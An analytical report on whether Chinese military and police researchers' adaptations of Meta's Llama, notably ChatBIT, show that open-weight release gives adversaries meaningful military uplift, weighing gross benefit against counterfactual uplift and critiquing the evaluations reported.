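# Whether PLA use of Llama shows that open-weight release gives adversaries meaningful military uplift

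## What is the dispute, and what would count as military uplift?

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had built a military tool on Llama, a family of language models that the American company Meta publishes for anyone to download. Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* drew on a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, who had adapted an early Llama model for military dialogue and question answering. The researchers called the result ChatBIT and meant it to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. Meta's terms forbid military use, and Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, called any use by the Chinese military unauthorised. The reporters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and its makers had not stated whether it had entered service.

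People in US national security and technology circles were already arguing over whether firms such as Meta should publish their models when the ChatBIT story appeared. Some took the story as proof that publishing a model arms America's adversaries, while others thought it proved very little because the tool looked weak, China had its own models, or Chinese researchers could also learn from unpublished American models. Much of the disagreement depends on what the Chinese military would have had without Llama, which nobody could determine from the ChatBIT paper alone.

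### The PLA, and how a model changes hands

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces as a whole, including the navy, air force and rocket force. Its leading research body is the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the parent of two of the three institutions behind ChatBIT. Much Chinese military AI research comes from outside the uniformed ranks, including from defence conglomerates such as the aircraft maker AVIC and universities that work with them. "PLA-linked" is a loose label for all of these. A PLA-linked paper may have been written to meet a commander's requirement or just because two engineers were curious. *Artificial Eyes*, a 2025 study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence by the security firm Recorded Future, warns that the papers, patents and purchasing records it uses do not necessarily represent official PLA policy.

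A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. A model has open weights if its developer publishes those numbers so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Llama is open in this sense. Journalists and officials often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of their developers keep the training data and training pipeline to themselves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights too, and others can use the model only through a hosted service, where the developer can monitor use, limit it or cut a customer off.

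*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models: broader access, greater customisability, local operation on the user's own hardware, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and weak monitoring. For an army, local operation is probably the most valuable, because a staff officer can put secret documents into a model on a sealed military network without any foreign company seeing them. The inability to withdraw the model matters more for policy. Meta can object to how the PLA uses Llama but cannot take back copies, so a decision to release a model cannot be reversed if evidence of harm emerges later.

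Few users train a model from scratch. Most take a general-purpose base model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The ChatBIT team did this with military dialogue records. One common method, low-rank adaptation, greatly reduces the computation needed. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to each large one. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers and a "rank" of 8, the additions hold 80,000 numbers (two matrices of 5,000 by 8), compared with 25 million in the original. The fine-tuner gets the base model's general ability without having to train it. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the whole Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours on high-end chips, or around $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. That gives a rough idea of what a download saves, which is a lot of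 money for a university laboratory but very little for the armed forces of a great power. The estimate excludes staff, data and failed attempts.

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. This requires the teacher's answers but not its weights, so it also works with closed models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which involved distillation. The full text, carried by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline, includes a case in which researchers in a PLA unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used those summaries to train a domestic model to run entirely inside military networks.

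### Two readings of the same papers

Cheung (2024), *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, made the fullest early case that open weights arm adversaries. Published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, on the day of the Reuters story, it argued that Chinese adaptations of Llama "are improving the country's national defense capabilities". The argument is roughly that Meta gives away general language ability, which is the expensive part of a military assistant, and PLA-linked teams then add what Meta does not have, such as military vocabulary and records, at small cost. The licence forbids this, but no Chinese court would enforce Meta's terms against the PLA, and Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers". Besides ChatBIT, Cheung found engineers at AVIC and at the arms maker NORINCO experimenting with Llama 2. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation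 of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, repeats the point about enforcement and calls for shared international rules. If the argument is right, it grows stronger with each release, because a better base model gives the PLA more to build on.

This side is plainly correct about access. PLA-linked researchers downloaded Llama, modified it for purposes its licence prohibits, and suffered no evident consequence. Meta conceded the point when it responded that the use was unauthorised. It remains open whether this access is "improving" the PLA's military capabilities.

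Sceptics dispute the claim of uplift in three ways. The first is to argue that the fine-tunes were weak. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogue records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (word fragments) that go into most large models. In a later version of the same story, carried by Pakistan Today, a Meta spokesperson dismissed the model as a "single, and outdated" one. Meta had an obvious interest in saying so. Pineau's comparison is also less damning than it sounds, because a fine-tuning dataset is always tiny beside the data used to train the base model. Developers start from a base model so that a small dataset will be enough. Only tests of ChatBIT can show whether it was any good.

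Another reply is that China had comparable models of its own, so Llama was convenient but not necessary. Meta's spokesperson called Llama's role "irrelevant" given the more than a trillion dollars that Meta says China is investing in AI, but spending does not show that China had comparable models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 analysis of PLA purchasing documents, offers better evidence. It reports requests for models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. But the examples it quotes come from 2025, and the ChatBIT team was at work by the first half of 2024 with a base model older than that. These examples therefore do not show that a Chinese model was good enough when the team made its choice.

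The remaining reply is that the capability would have reached China even if Meta had kept Llama closed, through distillation, scientific collaboration or theft of the weights. In 2024 Pomfret and Pang quoted William Hannas of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, who saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because the two countries' best scientists work together so much. The distillation papers have since strengthened the argument. Much of that evidence comes from Cheung, who analysed more than 60 of the papers in the 2026 Reuters review and regards distillation as a danger in its own right. But a distilled model picks up only selected abilities of its teacher, and the company that runs the teacher can at least try to detect and stop distillation, whereas nobody can stop the use of weights that have already been downloaded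 in China.

People on both sides conflate these replies. The claim that ChatBIT was weak concerns how much the PLA got out of Llama at all. It applies only to the model ChatBIT was built on, because the failings of a small, early Llama do not limit what a later release could do. The claims about Chinese models and about leakage concern what the PLA would have had without Llama, and their truth does not depend on how well ChatBIT worked. Deciding between all these claims requires a measure that separates the two questions.

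### Gross benefit and counterfactual uplift

Take some military task and let V stand for the value of doing it with a given tool, after subtracting what the tool costs in money, labour and risk. Value might mean minutes saved, errors avoided or ships found. There are then two quantities that people might have in mind when they talk about uplift:

- Gross benefit = V(released model) − V(no model)
- Counterfactual uplift = V(released model) − V(best alternative)

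The best alternative is whatever the PLA would have used without the release. It could be a Chinese model, a distilled copy of a closed American one, older software, or more analysts. The PLA could always do without a model, so counterfactual uplift cannot exceed gross benefit. The two are equal only when no alternative would have helped.

In an example with invented numbers, an intelligence analyst takes 60 minutes to write a report unaided, 40 minutes with a fine-tuned Llama and 42 minutes with a fine-tuned Chinese model. The gross benefit of Llama is 20 minutes, but the counterfactual uplift is 2 minutes, because an analyst without Llama would have used the Chinese model. A journalist could truthfully write that an American model had cut the time for the report by a third, even though withholding the model would have added 2 minutes to the report.

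Small changes to the alternative move the answer a long way while the gross benefit stays where it was:

| Invented case | Minutes with Llama | Minutes with the best alternative | Gross benefit | Counterfactual uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese fine-tune takes 42 minutes | 40 | 42 | 20 | 2 |
| No alternative is usable for this task | 40 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| A Chinese fine-tune takes 38 minutes | 40 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
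| The 42-minute Chinese model would have been a 50-minute one if its developers had not learned from Llama | 40 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

For the 38-minute Chinese model, subtraction gives minus 2, but the PLA can use the better tool, so the uplift from the release is zero. The last row shows indirect uplift, which is military benefit that comes through Chinese models an American release helped to build. Of the 10 minutes there, 2 come from using Llama itself and 8 from Llama's contribution to its Chinese rival. People who answer "China has its own models" need to know how much indirect uplift there is, because they are assuming the Chinese model would have been the same without the release.

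The idea is an application of what Kapoor and colleagues call marginal risk. They published their framework in February 2024, while the US Department of Commerce was preparing its own report on open weights, and their complaint was that people kept counting every harm an open model could contribute to and not the harm it added. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for instance, but so can the internet. They propose that an analyst work through six steps:

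1. Name the threat, including who the actor is and what resources it has.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models.
3. Establish the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new or modified defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Using this framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, where attackers and defenders had long had similar tools, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people, where open models made laborious work easy. They also found the analysis incomplete in six of seven earlier studies of misuse. They concluded that those six studies could not by themselves establish an increase in risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

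The framework needs some adapting, because none of the seven kinds of misuse they surveyed is the ordinary modernisation of a foreign army. The actor here is a state with money, engineers and computers, so its existing capability is higher and a free download tends to add less. The task has to be specific, since "intelligence" covers both summarising newspapers and finding submarines. Defences become the things American forces can do in response, such as deception or better encryption. The 2024 debate was weak on the fourth step. Cheung describes ChatBIT beating Vicuna-13B, but both models were derived from Llama, so the comparison cannot show how the PLA would have managed without it.

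Kapoor and colleagues also insist that analysts state their baseline explicitly and not assume that a closed release is safe by definition. The right baseline depends on which policy is being judged. If the question is whether Meta should have published Llama or sold access to it, the baseline includes everything the PLA could have extracted from a paid service, but it excludes this if the question is whether Meta should have built Llama at all. The framework measures added risk but not the benefits of release, a limit Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, so a positive uplift figure alone does not justify keeping a model closed.

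### Time gained

Counterfactual uplift as defined above applies to a single moment, but the best alternative improves over time. It is therefore also useful to measure how much sooner the PLA could do something because of the release. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose that the 42-minute Chinese model appears six months after Llama, that nothing else is usable before then, and that the PLA's analysts write 1,000 reports a month. For the first six months, Llama saves 20 minutes on each of 6,000 reports, or 2,000 hours. For the next six, it saves 2 minutes on each compared with the Chinese model, or 200 hours. The counterfactual uplift over the year is 2,200 hours, against a gross benefit of 4,000, and over nine-tenths of that uplift comes before the Chinese model appears.

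Real gaps seem to be roughly this size. In written testimony for an April 2026 hearing of the US House select committee on China, Kyle Chan wrote that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American frontier. If an American company openly released its best model, the PLA might therefore gain roughly that much time. It would gain less, and possibly nothing, from a model well behind the frontier.

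Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on the task and on whether the PLA can turn a model into a working system before the lead runs out. It hardly matters for routine paperwork, but it could matter for finding flaws in an opponent's networks, because an intruder who gets in during those months may still be there when they end.

### From downloaded weights to military effect

Downloading a model does not by itself help an army. The model must go through adaptation, testing, procurement, fielding and use before it can affect a conflict, and each step leaves a different kind of evidence.

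Adaptation means getting the model to run and fine-tuning it for a military purpose. A paper or patent that names the base model, the data and the results is reasonable evidence of adaptation, and the ChatBIT paper is an example. The adapted model itself would be better evidence, since outsiders could test it. Adaptation is not much of an obstacle for the PLA. The weights of a 13-billion-parameter model like ChatBIT's base take up about 26 gigabytes in the usual format, which fits on a single data-centre chip. Tse and colleagues note that the largest current open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. They conclude that misuse of frontier models is mostly limited to well-resourced actors, and the PLA is surely one of them.

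Testing should establish whether the tool works for people other than its makers, on real material and under bad conditions. The evidence would be published trials with a stated baseline, ideally run by the units that would rely on the tool. A benchmark score in a developer's own paper falls well short of this. PLA institutions appear to take testing seriously. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an October 2025 survey from the Jamestown Foundation, portrays even the bodies that favour DeepSeek's models as cautious, and the claimed benefits still have to pass "PLA-grade verification". Evaluators at Chinese defence research institutes had complained of fluctuating response times and of tests too small to support statistical conclusions.

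Procurement leaves the richest public record. Procurement notices, which are either requests or contract awards, show what the PLA sought to buy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and read a large subset closely. Many involved small sums and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than settled programmes. The short deadlines also suggest that a six-month lead is not negligible relative to the PLA's own pace. An award is stronger evidence than a request because it shows that a supplier existed and a buyer committed money. Jamestown found that private firms had won most of the contracts for tools built around DeepSeek. Neither kind of notice proves that anything worked, and Probasco and colleagues say explicitly that their documents do not show whether the proposals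 led to workable solutions that the PLA adopted.

Fielding means that ordinary units have the system and know how to operate it. Evidence could come from training manuals, maintenance contracts or photographs from exercises. Robot dogs illustrate how fielding differs from procurement. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not determine whether the tender had been fulfilled. However, Chinese state media had released images of armed Unitree robot dogs in military drills. Those images show that some units had the machines, but not how well they performed. A fielded language model could go unnoticed for a long time because software is harder to photograph.

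Use is the step that matters most and the hardest to observe. The evidence would be a difference in outcomes, such as a target found sooner or a plan changed because of the model's output. Without a war, the closest substitute would be records from a large exercise run with and without the tool. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how the systems in their notices performed in tests or operations. Even a real time saving may not affect outcomes, for example if a report is ready 20 minutes earlier but the commander still receives it at the morning briefing.

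The public record can both understate and overstate PLA capability. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, estimates that Chinese military journals publish work one to two years after it is done, so the papers show a minimum level of PLA capability. Secrecy presumably also increases as a system nears service. The lack of public evidence that the PLA has fielded a Llama-based tool is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. But researchers everywhere have reasons to make a prototype sound ready for use, and most prototypes in any army are never fielded. A paper on its own should raise one's estimate of eventual military effect modestly.

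Progress along these steps does not by itself establish counterfactual uplift. A photograph of ChatBIT running on a staff officer's desk, for example, would show that the PLA had fielded a Llama derivative, which would be new information. To establish uplift, one would also have to know what the officer would have used if Meta had never published Llama.

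## How capable were the Chinese military systems built on Llama?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed ChatBIT, the best documented of these systems, for a fairly narrow use, which was to help analysts with open-source intelligence drawn from public material such as news sites. They thought the models researchers were using hallucinated too badly for this work, producing false statements as fluently as true ones, so they fine-tuned a model on military questions and answers. Their article, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, appeared in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT).

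### Who built ChatBIT, and from what

Three of the six authors, including the first-named, Zhang Huaping, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which is probably where the "BIT" in "ChatBIT" comes from. A fourth was at Minzu University of China. The other two worked at AMS institutes, Geng Guotong at the Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. Pomfret and Pang counted three institutions, but these affiliations make four. The journal's record lists only one grant, from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a civilian funder. This looks more like a university project with military partners than a system that a PLA command ordered, although the AMS authors presumably had a use in mind for it.

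The team started from LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on about 100,000 dialogue records. Cheung cites their paper as a case of low-rank adaptation, a method that takes little compute and leaves the original weights unchanged. Press coverage called the data "military dialogue records", but the team collected them online. ChatBIT could have picked up military vocabulary and many public facts from them, but probably little that a patient analyst could not find with a search engine.

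### What the test scores measured

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot, on military knowledge questions. ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on the BLEU measure and 3.21, 2.26 and 1.59 points higher on three versions of the ROUGE measure. They concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information.

Cheung overstates the relevance of BLEU and ROUGE by calling them "military-relevant benchmarks". BLEU is a formula for scoring machine translation, and ROUGE is a family of formulas for scoring summaries. Both count the words that a model's answer shares with a reference answer prepared beforehand. Neither measures whether the answer is true.

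BLEU starts from the model's answer. The evaluator works out what share of its single words also occur in the reference, then does the same for its runs of two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of the product of those four shares, with a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE starts from the reference. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that turn up in the answer, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. (Many evaluators report a blend of each ROUGE share with its counterpart for the answer's words, but this does not affect the argument here.)

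Suppose that an analyst asks how many targets a certain radar can follow, and that the reference answer is "The radar can track ten targets at once." Two invented models reply:

| Answer | True? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The radar can track two targets at once." | No | 50 | 87.5 | 71.4 | 87.5 |
| "It follows up to ten aircraft simultaneously." | Yes | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

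The false answer shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 5 of its 7 two-word sequences, 3 of its 6 three-word sequences and 1 of its 5 four-word sequences. The product of those shares is 0.0625, whose fourth root is 0.5, or 50 on a scale of 100. The true answer shares only the word "ten". Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of cases like this, but a wrong number still lowers a model's score very little, even though the number may be the most important part of an intelligence report.

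The example also helps put ChatBIT's average lead of 2.4 points in perspective. A perfect copy of the reference would score 100, so changing a single word lowered the first answer's BLEU score by 50 points. Small differences in phrasing, which fine-tuning tends to produce, could therefore easily account for the lead. If the test questions came from the same collection as the training records, which is common practice, ChatBIT would have learned the usual length and openings of the reference answers, and its scores would have risen even if it had learned no new facts. Chinese is also written without spaces between words, so an evaluator has to choose whether to count characters or words, and that choice changes every score.

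Chinese military researchers also use more informative measures than ROUGE-1. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* describes a system that picks out names, places, dates and weapons from open-source text. It reports precision (the share of the system's findings that were correct) and recall (the share of the things to be found that it did find). For weapons and equipment, precision was 90% and recall 65%. An intelligence officer can use these figures to judge how far to rely on the system, which isn't possible with ChatBIT's 3.21 points of ROUGE-1. The system misses about one weapon in three, so a person still has to read the documents if a missed weapon would matter.

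### The opponent, and the "90%" claim

Vicuna was an odd choice of comparison if the aim was to measure ChatBIT's ability. The research group LMSYS made it in March 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's first LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. The training cost around $300, according to LMSYS's launch post, *Vicuna* (2023). Vicuna was more than a year old when the ChatBIT paper came out.

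Because both models were built on Llama, the test measures at best what the Chinese team's own data and training added. LMSYS later rebuilt Vicuna on Llama 2, so the two models may have used different generations of Llama. To measure Llama's contribution, Zhang and colleagues would have had to fine-tune a Chinese base model on the same 100,000 records and test both models on the same questions. Little prevented this, since *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source intelligence tool built that same year on a Chinese GLM model at an institute of the missile maker CASIC.

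Even as a test of the fine-tuning, the comparison favored ChatBIT. Vicuna had no special training in military matters. It was probably weak in Chinese too, since Chinese researchers cited by Cheung complained that Llama itself had seen too little Chinese text to handle the language's nuances. A competent team with 100,000 records on military matters ought to beat such a model on the team's own questions.

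Much of ChatBIT's reputation rests on a 90% figure that nobody measured for it. Pomfret and Pang reported that it outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's powerful ChatGPT-4". Cheung gave a similar figure for Vicuna, but qualified it with "allegedly". A reader could easily conclude that the PLA had a model at least nearly as good as GPT-4.

The 90% figure comes from the Vicuna launch post, whose title includes the phrase "Impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT Quality". LMSYS had GPT-4 grade the answers of several chatbots, and it rated Vicuna's at more than 90% of the quality of those from ChatGPT and Google's Bard. At the time, ChatGPT ran by default on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. The note for the asterisk describes the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific" and calls for more rigorous work. The press account wrongly presented GPT-4 as the standard of comparison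 and omitted this caveat. It also encouraged readers to apply a result about general conversation in early 2023 to a different model that answers questions about military affairs. The figure shows at most that Vicuna was a decent chatbot for its size and date.

### Two sample questions and four opinions

Cheung reports two of the questions the ChatBIT team used to compare the models. One was about the United States Army Research Laboratory. ChatBIT described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. The other asked the models to explain "combat power contribution rate and combat effectiveness correlation", two concepts used to evaluate weapons systems. ChatBIT analyzed them in depth, while Vicuna's answer was superficial.

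These examples are more informative than the scores because someone judged the content of the answers. They suggest that fine-tuning taught ChatBIT some Chinese military jargon that a general chatbot lacked. But the first question was about a laboratory with a public website, and the second was textbook material. Developers also tend to publish examples that went well. Neither question tested the skills intelligence analysts need, such as weighing contradictory reports or noticing that a source has changed its story.

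According to Cheung, ChatBIT "appears to be a powerful model", and its makers regard its performance as proof that it is ready for military question answering, situational analysis and operational support. In the passage that Pomfret and Pang quoted, the makers are more tentative, describing strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making as uses to explore in the future, after "technological refinement".

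Kyle Miller, a research analyst at Georgetown's CSET, took nearly the opposite view from Cheung. The trade site Mobile World Live quoted Miller as saying the researchers had created "a simple Q and A bot that could answer basic questions about the military". Miller saw nothing in the paper to suggest that the bot would be very useful for military applications, especially compared with newer Chinese models. The published evidence fits Miller's description better than Cheung's, because the reported scores and sample answers don't go beyond basic questions and the test had no bearing on operations.

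Compared with the datasets used for other fine-tunes, ChatBIT's 100,000 records were ample for teaching a model a style and a subject, which weakens the doubt that Meta's Joelle Pineau raised about them. LMSYS used 70,000 conversations to make Vicuna, a chatbot that people took seriously. *大语言模型在军队信息服务工作中应用探索 (2025)*, a Chinese study of language models for the PLA's news and information work, used little more than 500 items and a smaller Chinese base model. Pineau's stronger objection was to ask what new capabilities the ChatBIT team had achieved. If the records came from the open internet, more of them would have made ChatBIT a better reference source but would not have given it a new kind of capability.

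Zhang and colleagues, who built ChatBIT, wrote that existing large language models hallucinated too severely to be applied directly to military open-source intelligence. They were describing the problem ChatBIT was meant to solve, so their remark doesn't show that ChatBIT itself was unreliable. But they evaluated ChatBIT with BLEU and ROUGE, which barely detect hallucination, as the radar example shows. A model that invents a plausible number in an otherwise standard sentence will still score very well. The reported results therefore don't show whether ChatBIT hallucinated less than Vicuna, or whether it hallucinated little enough for an analyst to trust it.

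Others in the PLA had the same worry. According to Recorded Future, researchers at the AMS centre where Geng worked warned in February 2024 that building ChatGPT-like tools into the PLA's command and control could have catastrophic consequences because of the tools' limits. In some of the firm's scenarios for the PLA's experiments with generative AI, the PLA misreads poor results, uses the technology where it is unsuitable, and ends up with worse intelligence than before. The gross benefit of a downloaded model would then be negative. A team that judges its models by word overlap seems prone to this kind of mistake, though PLA evaluators may well apply stricter tests before they adopt anything.

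There is no public sign that ChatBIT was adopted, and a few days after the Reuters story, Fortune (2024) reported that it was unclear whether anyone was using it. In December 2024 the same AMS centre filed a related patent application, with Geng as first-named inventor, for fine-tuning a general model to write short Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. Recorded Future found that the application mentions Llama and four other models, three of them Chinese. Writing news briefs is a less ambitious task than supporting operational decisions, and a language model can probably do it.

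### Which Llama was it?

Accounts of ChatBIT differ on its underlying model, even between versions of the same Reuters story. In the version published by the South African *Daily Maverick*, Pomfret and Pang wrote that the researchers had used "the Llama 2 13B large language model" that Meta released in February 2023. In another, reproduced by the site OODA Loop, they called it "an earlier Llama 13B". The Japan Times printed "an earlier Llama 2 13B" and dropped the date, leaving a broken sentence. Cheung describes the 13B model as "based on Llama 2", but also says it was trained on one trillion tokens and dates it to a February 2023 Meta paper.

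Those details cannot all be right, because Llama 2 did not exist in February 2023. The ChatBIT team almost certainly built on Meta's first model, then spelled LLaMA, which Meta announced on 24 February in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). Llama 2 followed in July. The size of the corpus also fits the first model. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported on launch day that Meta had trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on one trillion tokens, and Llama 2 was trained on about twice as many. Cheung adds that the base model outperformed OpenAI's older GPT-3, which Meta's researchers had claimed of the first LLaMA-13B in a line that the programmer Simon Willison quoted at the time in his own *Introducing LLaMA*. Zhang and colleagues also call their base model "LLaMA-13B", with no 2 and with the capital letters that Meta used for the first generation.

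The distinction between the two models matters because Meta released them differently. It offered the first LLaMA for research only, under a noncommercial licence, and decided case by case who could have it. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, someone leaked the weights on the message board 4chan. Users put copies on the developer sites GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests. Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version to run on a laptop. It is unclear how the ChatBIT team obtained its copy. Researchers at a Beijing university could have applied to Meta for access or downloaded the leaked weights.

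ChatBIT is therefore a poor example of what happens when a company publishes its weights, because Meta had not published these. It is better evidence that a company that gives weights to many outsiders will lose control of them, even if it vets each applicant. People who want models closed can argue from this that there is no good option between keeping weights inside the company and releasing them to everyone. Those who favour openness can argue that a ban on publication would not have stopped the PLA's partners, who got the model even though Meta had withheld it from the public. That second argument is incomplete, because a rule that also barred Meta from sharing weights with outside researchers would have prevented this leak, although it would have shut out the scientists Meta wanted to reach.

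The leak may have made little difference to what the team could have done by June 2024. Meta released Llama 2 openly in July 2023, eleven months before the paper appeared, so a team without the first LLaMA could have started from Llama 2. The researchers' use of the older model suggests they began early or were in no hurry to have the best base model available.

Meta dismissed ChatBIT's base model as "single, and outdated". It was fair to call the model outdated, since the first LLaMA was sixteen months old when the ChatBIT paper came out and Meta had released two newer generations by then. But Meta was wrong to call it "single", because other Chinese military researchers were using Llama 2. Their projects attracted much less attention than ChatBIT, but they are more clearly relevant to an argument about open release because they didn't depend on a leak.

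### The other systems

Four further uses of Llama recur in the debate. As far as the published accounts go, they look like this:

| Who | Base model | Task | Baseline | Reported result | Sign of fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVIC engineers | Llama 2 | Choosing jamming tactics in simulated air combat | Reinforcement learning alone; human operators | Reward scores up by 25–31% | Still in testing in late 2024 |
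| NORINCO researchers | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Controlling simulated forces in exercises | None reported | No figures | None |
| NUDT inventors | Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B | Planning how to process satellite data | None reported | No figures | None; a patent application |
| Police researchers | Llama, version unclear | Summarising and sorting police reports | None reported | No figures | Under study in one city |

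The AVIC project is the only one with a measured result and the closest to combat. When an enemy radar tracks an aircraft, the crew can try to jam it with signals that drown out the aircraft's echo or create false targets. Radars change their signals to escape jamming, so the jammer has to keep changing its signals too. Engineers at AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, which developed the J-20 stealth fighter, worked on this problem with Northwestern Polytechnical University. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to choose actions with higher rewards.

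According to Cheung, the engineers used Llama 2 to choose the best parameters for disrupting the enemy's radar, and reinforcement-learning agents then made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In one simulation, this raised reward scores by roughly 25 to 31 percent, which Cheung says means more successful jamming and fewer ineffective actions.

The significance of that result depends on how the simulator awarded points. If a simulator gave 10 points for each second in which the radar lost the aircraft and took away 5 for each wasted transmission, an agent could go from 100 points to 130 by wasting six fewer transmissions, without hiding the aircraft any longer. The AVIC engineers presumably designed their rewards more carefully, but a percentage increase in reward still does not translate into the same percentage increase in aircraft that survive. The simulated radar may also be easier to fool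 than a real one, whose behaviour the other side keeps secret.

Press reports made the system sound further along. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, which drew on the *South China Morning Post*, reported that it beat both pure reinforcement learning and skilled human operators and could change its tactics up to ten times a second. The order of work differs in this account: reinforcement learning first processes the sensor data, the results go to the language model as text, and its decisions become commands to the jammer. A language model writes one word fragment at a time, so in a tenth of a second it could probably manage only a very short reply, and even that would require a powerful chip on board the aircraft. iHLS's *Electronic Warfare Drones Enhanced with AI Power*, a report on an Israeli security site, lists hardware limits, model size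 and security among the experts' caveats. The Decoder also reports that the project is in the testing phase.

If the AVIC result holds up, it is evidence that the agents did better with a language model than without one, at least inside a simulator. It is much weaker evidence that the benefit depended on Llama, because none of these accounts mentions a trial with another language model in its place. The engineers reportedly trained their model on radar literature, combat logs, weapons inventories and military manuals, mostly in Chinese and partly classified. If so, much of the useful knowledge was China's own, and Meta contributed the general ability to read and reason about such material, which a Chinese model of similar quality might have provided equally well.

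The work at NORINCO was more preliminary. Researchers at one of its institutes presented a paper at a systems engineering conference in August 2024 on computer-generated forces, the software-controlled units used in training exercises. These units tend to follow fixed scripts, so officers who train against them can learn to beat the script rather than the enemy. The researchers proposed using a language model, with Llama 2 as their example, to assess the situation, set objectives for the units and vary their behaviour more. Cheung calls this work exploration that could "potentially" improve the PLA's training, and reports no trial in which it did. The idea is sensible, and a hallucinating model can do only limited harm in an exercise. But more varied behaviour is not necessarily more realistic, and an army that practises against an implausible enemy may learn the wrong lessons.

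In the example that Recorded Future describes from NUDT's October 2024 patent application, the language model coordinates image analysis done by other software. A user asks for information about a reconnaissance target, and the system works out that the request involves survey data and imagery, arranges for the data to be prepared, and has the target area analysed. Summaries that describe this as processing satellite imagery with Llama can wrongly suggest that the model examines the images itself. The system could save time for people who do not know which program to run on which file, but the quality of the analysis would still depend on the specialised image software, which is not based on Llama. The application refers repeatedly to Llama 2 7B and to Code Llama 7B, a variant that Meta trained for programming. Both are small enough for modest hardware, and the application's title includes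 the word "lightweight" to describe the model. OpenAI's logo also appears in the diagrams, but Recorded Future could not tell whether the inventors had used any of OpenAI's tools.

The police case often appears in the same lists, but it does not concern the PLA. Pomfret and Pang cited a June 2024 paper as describing how Llama "had been used" for "intelligence policing", to process large amounts of data and improve police decisions. Cheung, in a longer account, wrote only that a Llama-based model could extract important details from reports, write incident summaries and classify events, so that officers could spend more time on emergencies. Cheung added that researchers were studying how to put this into practice in places such as Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang Province. Of all the tasks here, this one suits a small language model best, because police forces produce a lot of repetitive text and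 a clerk can check a summary against the original. Such a system could draw on social media posts and surveillance transcripts, which makes it a serious matter for civil liberties in China, but it provides very little evidence about military uplift.

Cheung concluded from cases like these that Llama had become "a preferred model" for Chinese military and security work. The patent evidence that Recorded Future collected is more mixed. A September 2024 application from the AMS Systems Engineering Institute, for summarising open-source intelligence, names several versions of Llama, but also ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, three Google DeepMind models and various Chinese ones. Inventors often list every model they can think of so that the patent covers them all, and being listed does not show that anyone ran the model. In purchasing records, Recorded Future identified three likely attempts by the PLA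 and the defence industry to acquire generative AI for intelligence work. Its descriptions of them do not mention Llama, and the only developer they point to is OpenAI.

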